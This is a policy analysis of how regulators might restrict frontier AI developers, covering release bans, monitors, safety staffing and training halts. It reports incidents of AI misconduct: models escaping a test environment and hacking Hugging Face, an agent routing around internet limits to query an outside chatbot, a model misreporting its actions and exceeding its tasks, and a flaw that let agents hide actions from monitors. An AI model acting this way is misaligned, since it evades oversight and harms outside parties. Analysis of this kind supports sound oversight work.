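Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done under a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a technique on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator could use the scale to choose between a warning, a partial suspension and a full suspension. But developers have an interest in scores that keep their models on sale, so outsiders should do the scoring.

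The order also gave companies a reason not to report problems. Amazon was right to report the problem to Anthropic, but within days the model was offline and some Amazon employees were joking that their company had "snitched." A partner that finds the next bypass may hesitate to mention it to officials. Smaller, more predictable responses would make reporting easier.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

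In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. No regulator had ordered this. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

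The faults were closely linked to the model's main selling point, which was that OpenAI had designed it for long tasks with little human help. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent when a task gets hard and preventing it from acting without authorization.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited about seven weeks for a replacement, but the hold, unlike a suspension, took away nothing they were already using. Because OpenAI acted on its own test results instead of an outsider's report, it did not have to prove anything to anyone first.

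The weakness is that OpenAI set the standard itself and could have lowered it. Seven weeks is also a short time to change how a model behaves, and customers have to trust that the new model meets the standard the old one missed. A regulator could improve on this by having outside testers run the same tests on both models and forbidding release until the successor passes, as the FDA does with trials that companies pause themselves.

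### What a release ban cannot reach

A ban on release does not stop a company from using a model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models that played a key role was unreleased. A ban on releasing it would not have prevented the break-in, since outsiders already had no access to it. OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

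A company can voluntarily limit internal use of an unreleased model. While GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI describes isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies, monitoring everything the model does, and requiring an alignment evaluation before any internal use. A regulator could make measures like these compulsory as part of a release ban.

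The June order restricted internal use, but almost by accident. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, while American colleagues doing the same work could still use them. This disrupted the company's research without making internal use any safer.

Orders also cannot reach published weights, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman's reason: "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back." OpenAI published the weights the following month. For an open-weight model, a regulator has to refuse or hold the release, because a suspension or recall would come too late.

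Much of what a hosted model has produced cannot be recalled either. Customers keep its answers, and a rival may have used thousands of them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Switching off the original model does not affect the abilities of the rival's model.

Finally, research continues under these orders. Boeing kept building the grounded MAX for most of 2019 and had about 400 finished aircraft in storage by December, when it announced it would stop production. Stored aircraft are expensive but harmless, whereas a developer can use an unreleased model during the same months to write code, run experiments and help train its successor.

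### Whether a ban without internal limits raises risk

One argument against a ban is that it leaves only the company's own people testing the model in daily use, whereas Amazon found the Fable 5 bypass within days of the release. Officials and the public also know less about what the company can do, and outside security teams lose a tool for repairing their systems.

A ban also frees chips for research. In the earlier example, a developer has 1 million chips and uses 500,000 of them to serve customers. If 200,000 of those run the banned model, the company can move them to research, raising the number of chips for experiments, training and research agents from 500,000 to 700,000, a 40 percent increase. A company that expects a ban may keep its strongest models for its own research instead of releasing them.

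The other answer is that the company would have used the model internally anyway, so a ban removes the danger of outside misuse and leaves the danger from internal use roughly unchanged. Attackers need access to the model, and a ban cuts the number of people with access from hundreds of millions, in the case of Fable 5, to a few thousand employees at most. It also reduces the company's income, which pays for the next data centers, and eases the pressure on rivals to rush out a response. A developer that cannot sell its best model also has a strong reason to fix it.

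Both answers are plausible because they concern different dangers. A ban reduces the risk that criminals will use the model, even without internal limits. But it does little to prevent the model from acting without permission or speeding up research beyond what people can check, and it may increase these dangers by freeing chips. A short ban is more likely to speed up research than a long one, because a company can reassign chips within days, while lost income takes months or years to slow its construction of data centers.

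A regulator can avoid most of this problem by adding limits on internal use to any ban that lasts more than a few days. The developer could keep using the model only for the purposes it served on the day of the order, and with no more agents than were running then. Chips that had served customers could run other products or safety tests, but not capability research. An embedded evaluator would need to check these limits, as with any other limit on internal use.

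## Imposed monitors, safety staff and changes of management

Limits on internal use work only if someone inside the company can check them, so the fourth rung places a monitor there. It also lets a regulator decide which safety jobs the company must fill and, in the worst cases, who may run the company. American regulators usually negotiate such terms instead of imposing them. The result is a consent order, a binding settlement in which a firm accepts duties and supervision without a full trial.

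### How a consent order works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, normally proceeds like this:

1. Its staff investigate and draft a complaint.
2. The company agrees to terms, usually without admitting that it broke the law, and gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal.
3. The commissioners vote on the order, invite public comment for 30 days and then make it final.
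4. The company reports on its compliance for as long as the order lasts, typically 20 years.
5. If the company breaks a term, the government can ask a federal court for a penalty for each violation.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. A consent order matters mainly because it lets the FTC seek fines if the company later breaks it.

Facebook went through this process twice. In 2012 it settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The settlement required an outside assessor to review its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that the company's privacy controls were effective from February 2015 to February 2017. But in December 2015 Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public found out from journalists in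 March 2018, and Facebook later estimated that the leak affected up to 87 million people.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stricter order. Its board had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, whom only a supermajority could remove. The company had to appoint compliance officers whom its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not dismiss. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers had to certify compliance personally every quarter, and a false certificate could bring civil and criminal penalties. Staff had to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch. Both orders required the FTC to approve the assessor, but the new one also required the assessor to gather evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said.

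Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left intact the business model that had given Facebook a reason to collect the data. A court did not approve the order until April 2020.

In May 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found serious gaps in the program. It proposed to stop Meta, as the company was now called, from launching products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program fully complied. Meta sued to prevent the change. The stricter assessor did report problems, which is some evidence that the new terms worked better than the old ones. But the FTC proposed to stop launches 11 years after the first order and four years after the $5 billion penalty, and a frontier developer would replace its best model many times in 11 years.

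The company also found cheaper ways to carry out its duties. In 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to have software handle up to 90 percent of its risk reviews, though Meta said people would still handle new and complicated cases. A developer with a similar duty could use its current model to approve the release of the next one, unless the order specified who must do the reviews.

An AI company may soon face terms like these. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control." If the two sides settle, an outside monitor would be an obvious term to ask for.

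### The monitor Boeing never had

An independent monitor is an outsider appointed under an order to check and report on whether a firm meets its duties. The criminal case against Boeing shows how hard it can be to get one appointed.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improved its compliance program. They had Boeing report on its own progress instead of requiring a monitor, partly because they thought the misconduct was neither widespread nor the work of senior managers.

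The panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet two days before the three-year agreement was due to end. In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, spend $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor for three years.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. He objected that the government would choose the monitor with almost no role for the court, and that following the monitor's advice was not a condition of Boeing's probation. He also objected to a clause about diversity in the choice of monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors under a new administration agreed to drop the charge, and Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor approved the dismissal that November, though he wrote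 that the agreement did not secure the accountability that public safety required.

Boeing did improve its factories in those years, but under pressure from the FAA, which already had inspectors on site and could block increases in production. A monitor appointed through a settlement depends on prosecutors, a judge and the company agreeing on the terms, and on the next administration keeping them. An AI regulator would do better to have a right of access to developers before anything goes wrong.

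### Do monitors change conduct?

There is little evidence on whether corporate monitors work. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no way of measuring whether its settlements with companies, with or without monitors, were working. Secrecy also makes monitors difficult to study. The bank HSBC had a monitor for five years after it admitted failures to prevent money laundering, and in 2017 an appeals court blocked the release of one of his reports.

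Better evidence comes from policing. Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, found that police killings fell by about 29 percent in American departments under federal consent decrees with court-appointed monitors, and did not find a comparable fall under milder forms of intervention. But the government tends to investigate departments after an especially bad period, so some of the improvement might have come anyway.

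The clearest result comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat on who picks and pays auditors. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants. For those plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for being accurate.

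Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Familiarity is also a problem. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less training, and when the factory paid for the audit. An evaluator who spends years inside one AI laboratory will understand it better, but may also come to share its views. Bank supervisors deal with this by moving their lead examiners to other banks every few years.

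### METR's review inside Anthropic

When Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, he compared them to bank examiners, who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic began the following month by giving six researchers from METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

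Small teams can do well on narrow questions. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But a short test like this can only show that weaknesses exist. To conclude that a company has no serious weaknesses, evaluators have to look almost everywhere.

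The most detailed example so far is a separate METR review, which Anthropic and METR had begun planning before Amodei's promise. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the review from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for the data analysis.

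METR's main evidence was an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

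Outsiders could not have found this from released products alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, accounted for much of the speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees who used the most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure deserves much less weight than the benchmarks, because it comes from informal polls and people are poor judges of their own speed.

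Anthropic published a risk report in August that covered automated research, and METR also saw the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which is the most important result for an intervention ladder. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If crossing the early-warning threshold had triggered a restriction, Anthropic's reading and METR's would have led to different rungs.

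In return for that access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

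The argument is reasonable, since spreading methods for automated research would make the danger worse. It also suited the interests of the company, which was two weeks away from going public. A regulator could avoid relying on the company's judgment by reading the full version in confidence, as bank supervisors do with examination reports.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

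The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors cannot read Slack, where employees discuss their work, and can talk only to certain people. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader study and wanted to look at internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's report about that break-in, and all three describe the pilot as a retreat from the promise.

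The rules on publication matter as much as access:

| | METR on Anthropic's misalignment report, October | METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November | Apollo at OpenAI | Facebook's assessor under the 2019 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsiders see | The company's internal report | Internal data and staff interviews | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Evidence they gather themselves |
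| What the company can withhold | The whole review | Any non-public information | Confidential details, though not because they are unfavorable | Nothing from the FTC, but much from the public |
| What readers learn about gaps | Whether there were any redactions | Whether redactions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions | Usually little |
| Who picks the outsiders | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Facebook, with the FTC's approval |

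The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on a company document and ended with no redactions. A company's veto matters even when it goes unused, because reviewers may choose their words with it in mind.

Apollo agreed to an unusual limit on publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. The limit protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence least likely to appear in documents.

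Few outside organizations have the skills to monitor developers, and those that do can easily lose their independence. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which helps it refuse payment from developers. Anyone who wants a laboratory's secrets also has a reason to attack its evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

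### Audits under the White House Accord and state law

In the White House Accord of September 29, six technology companies each agreed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that hears from both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

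Each company can therefore pick its auditor and largely decide what the auditor examines. This resembles Gujarat before the experiment. It also lets the companies present modest arrangements as fulfilling their commitments. OpenAI cites the Accord as a reason for its pilot, which is much narrower than Altman's earlier pledge.

The states are going further. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and relies on disclosure and government checks to keep them honest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, traces similar laws in New York and Illinois to SB 53 and concludes that California needs a stronger supply of outside assessors. Illinois's version requires audits. Whether an audit law also lets a regulator stop a model is a separate legal question.

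California passed a law in September 2026 to certify independent verification organizations, outside bodies qualified to review models for safety risks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the state to publish the criteria by May 1, 2027. Governor Newsom also asked for advice on whether large developers should have to host these organizations inside their laboratories, and whether the organizations should continually test a "kill switch" for each model. If the state requires hosting, it should also assign the organizations to companies and pay them from a common fee, so that developers don't choose among reviewers who want their business.

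### Safety staff

A monitor can report that nobody is doing certain safety work, but the company still has to do it. A regulator could require the company to employ a minimum number of safety staff, reserve a minimum share of its computing power for safety work, or name people with authority to stop work.

Late in 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and it is moving more than 100 others, UA.News reports. If that comes to 150 people in all, it would be just under 4 percent of a company with 4,000 employees. Anthropic did this voluntarily and markets itself on safety, so a regulator's order for a weak developer to move 5 percent of its staff would be demanding but possible.

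The best-known compute promise dates from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, left in 2024 and said the company had not kept the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety measures.

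Those are different promises. If a company had 100,000 chips when it promised 20 percent and has 1 million now, 20 percent of the old total gives its safety teams 20,000 chips, or 2 percent of its current chips. Twenty percent of the new total gives them 200,000, which is twice what the developer in the earlier example uses to train its next flagship. "Safety measures" also covers much more than research on control. If the classifiers that screen customers' requests take 50,000 chips, they fill a quarter of the 200,000-chip quota without adding any research.

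| Mandate | How to meet it on paper | What an inspector should check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of safety staff | Give product engineers new titles; hire beginners | What a random sample of them did last month |
| Share of compute | Count product work as safety; count from an old total; offer chips only when nobody else wants them | Logs of each job; safety teams' rejected requests |
| Named people who can stop work | Appoint someone junior, tell them late, or let their boss overrule them | Surprise drills; every stop, refusal and reversal |

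A headcount requirement would also do little for the industry as a whole, even if companies met it honestly, because there are few experienced safety researchers. A developer that must hire 100 quickly will take many of them from rivals, evaluators such as METR or the government. Moving capability researchers to safety work, as Anthropic is doing, adds to the total number of safety researchers and slightly slows work on the next model. A regulator should give more credit for that than for hiring.

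### What nuclear control rooms show

Federal rules require a nuclear plant with one reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on shift while the reactor is running. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed person must be at the controls. Each operator has passed a written and practical examination for that plant, and the rules limit the hours operators can work. Plant procedures let the operators shut the reactor down without asking a manager.

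Staffing numbers for nuclear reactors are based on the work a crew has to do in an emergency, and they can change. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a plan by the reactor designer NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one room, after the company tested crews in simulators. Nobody has done comparable tests for AI agents, so any particular number of safety staff at an AI laboratory would be a guess.

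A minimum staffing requirement can also fail completely even when the company meets it on paper. In March 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that the required operators were present but had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years, and the utility's top executives had left by the time it restarted.

Named posts still seem the most promising of the three for AI. They address the danger that an agent does damage while people wait for approval. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name nobody who may narrow a model's use, and named posts would fill that gap. They would also need only a modest number of staff. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about six after allowing for holidays, illness and training. A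 developer that wanted someone on duty for each of five large training runs would need about 30 people.

Safety staff who can stop a training run would need protection, because stopping a flagship run for a day could cost the company millions of dollars. The Facebook order offers a model, since only a committee of independent directors could dismiss the compliance officers. Safety staff's pay should not depend on release dates, and if a manager reverses a stop, the regulator should be told within a day or so. An inspector could also stage a false alarm and time the stop, which would be hard for a company to fake on paper.

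### Dismissing the managers

Adding staff will not help much if the managers are the problem, since those managers will decide whether to listen to the new staff. Under the bank ladder, a director or officer whom the regulator orders dismissed has ten days to ask for a review, and must then prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank. In a separate procedure, regulators can ban someone from banking for life, but only if they prove misconduct involving dishonesty or willful disregard for the bank's safety.

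The bank rules set different standards for dismissal and lifetime bans because the measures have different purposes. Dismissal under the ladder is a repair measure, which a regulator can order against honest managers who are failing. A lifetime ban is a sanction and needs proof of fault. An AI regulator would need both, since a chief executive who keeps missing safety deadlines isn't necessarily dishonest.

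Bank regulators also don't choose the successors. A troubled bank must notify its regulator at least 30 days before it appoints a director or senior executive, and the regulator can object. The Federal Reserve used a similar approach with Wells Fargo, which agreed to replace four directors and found the new ones itself.

### OpenAI's board and Altman, November 2023

No government has tried to remove the head of a frontier developer, but OpenAI's board did in 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on it. On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chairman, resigned the same day.

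The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. By Monday it had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft announced that morning that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and it offered jobs to anyone who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Murati and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

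OpenAI's board had full legal authority and still lost in five days. Employees could leave with most of what the company knew, and Microsoft had the money and hardware to let them continue their work elsewhere. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, a price that was unlikely to hold after a mass resignation. The directors also had no lasting replacement for the CEO ready, and their vague explanation gave employees little reason to side with them.

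The OpenAI episode is limited evidence about how staff would react to a regulator. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, so we don't know how staff would have reacted to a documented danger. A regulator could publish its findings, which the board did not do. It could also apply the same restrictions to the staff's new employer. Microsoft's offer to hire them would have been much less attractive if its new research group had been under OpenAI's restrictions.

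But a regulator can't make researchers stay. California, where most of the leading laboratories are, does not enforce contracts that bar people from working for a competitor. If a dismissal caused half the safety team to quit, the developer would be more dangerous, because it would have the same models and fewer people who understood them. Before ordering a dismissal, a regulator would want to know who was likely to leave and whether they included the people who monitor the agents.

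### Founders and successors

At some developers, a dismissed executive could also undo the dismissal through shareholder votes. Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of the votes at Meta. If a regulator removed him as chief executive, he could still elect a board that would appoint someone who followed his wishes. When regulators ban someone from banking, the law also forbids that person to vote for a bank's directors. Without a similar rule in an AI law, removal would have little effect on a founder with a majority of the votes. Where a founder can't realistically be removed, personal certification, as in the Facebook order, may achieve more, because an executive who can go to prison for a false statement has a reason to check whether it is true.

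Replacing a chief executive also makes sense only if the company can find a better one. Few people have run a frontier laboratory, and nearly all of them work for a rival or own a large stake in one. An outsider might take months to understand the models, and the staff who caused the trouble would keep working in the meantime. It will often make more sense to replace the executive closest to the failure, such as the head of security after a theft of weights or whoever overruled a halt. This disrupts the company less, and fewer employees are likely to resign over it.

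Letting officials choose the successor would also be dangerous, because an administration might install a loyalist or threaten executives who refused its requests. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that AI companies and the government do come into conflict over such requests. The bank rule is safer because the board proposes a candidate and the regulator can reject that person only on published grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a record of ignoring safety rules.

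Each developer's board could also name an officer to take over if the chief executive had to leave, and the regulator could review that person's record before any crisis. The officer would need to know the safety teams well and be someone the researchers would work for. OpenAI's board had to look for such a person over a weekend, after it had dismissed Altman.

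## Halting training runs

The top rung includes a halt to some or all training of new models, because an agent can escape a training environment in minutes, long before new managers could change how the laboratory works, which takes months.

### What a developer can stop

| Work | What it involves | What continues if only this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Thousands of chips working together for weeks or months | Improvement of existing models through later training |
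| Reinforcement learning | Many chips, largely producing attempts at tasks | Pretraining of the next model |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples | Sometimes only a few chips for a few hours | Nearly all other research |
| Training that uses tools | Reinforcement learning in which the model runs code or searches the web | Training on text alone |
| Internal research agents | Finished models that write code and run experiments | Research that people do themselves |

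Halting pretraining prevents the creation of a stronger model, so it suits a developer that cannot yet protect one from theft. It does not stop an agent that is already misbehaving. For that, the developer has to halt tool-using training and its research agents, because that is where a model can act on other computers. Halting fine-tuning needs the most caution. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so a regulator that halted it could keep a developer from fixing an unsafe model.

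### What happens when a run stops

During a run, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other data needed to resume training. If it saves one every hour, an abrupt stop wastes at most an hour of work, or $200,000 on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Leaving the same chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million, so the developer will want to use them to serve customers or run other experiments. Unless the order to halt also covers those experiments, it can speed up the rest of the developer's research.

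A checkpoint saved from a halted run is still a working model. Staff can run it, a thief can copy it, and an engineer can resume training from it with a few commands, without notifying anyone outside the company. A halt order should therefore specify who may load the checkpoints as well as which runs must stop.

Regulators would probably want safety research to continue during a halt. They could decide which work to allow based on where it runs, as OpenAI mostly did. In August 2026 it let work on its most dangerous models resume only in environments that met stricter security requirements, and it moved safety and alignment work into them first. An inspector can check whether a computer has an internet connection much more easily than why a researcher is running an experiment, and exempting work by its purpose would let the company decide what counts as safety.

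### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping the controlled environment where the company was testing them. They also broke into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

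OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then checked each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

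On August 7 OpenAI found that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber abilities, which gave the company another reason to slow down. On August 18 many Astra workloads had yet to move to stricter environments, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, dates that run's restart to August 28.

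The new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to larger models. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. For the most serious alerts, if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires extra compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored.

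### The September pause

A training run tested these arrangements on September 20, when an agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. It had a stored copy of the web but no permission to use the live internet. According to OpenAI's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, when the agent's searches failed, it found that the system that looks up internet addresses could still reach the outside world. It used that system to pass questions to a public chatbot, first asking for the capital of France to check that the route worked, then sending 18 more questions.

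The run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the half hour that OpenAI's August rules allow for the most serious alerts. The agent did little damage in that time, but a more capable one trying to copy weights could have done a great deal.

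OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had attacked its systems again to look for other gaps. It also decided never to resume training that model, although the training had already penalized this behavior.

The pause ended on October 1, at most 11 days after the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a Reuters report, says OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, but barred internet access during training. The report dates the incident to September 2, which conflicts with OpenAI's account. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), before restarting, the company had teams of agents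 try to break out of their environments and fixed the flaws they found.

By the company's account, then, it met both of its conditions. But it did not announce the restart until October 23, more than three weeks later. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research had reported the results of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. One weakness they found would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

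### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic announced on July 30 that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organizations. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Some contain only text problems, while others give the model a computer to operate, so a company can stop the risky ones and keep training in the rest.

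On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, WPXI reports. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is meanwhile strengthening the protection of its weights and revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. It has also begun to require tightly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Small-scale research continues, and if Anthropic isn't satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

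| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Break-in at Hugging Face; signs of Critical cyber abilities | Some tool use; reinforcement learning on models for release; largest planned run | Two weeks for the models for release; until August 28 for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Agent reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | At most 11 days |
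| Anthropic, summer | Probably Claude's break-ins at three organizations | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | No specific incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. On October 26, the company told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. The blogger accepts that some date moved, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9.

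### Voluntary and compulsory halts

All four halts were voluntary. They are good evidence that a laboratory can stop some of its most valuable work within days, keep the rest going and restart without lasting damage. They also suggest that laboratories can bear the cost for a few weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

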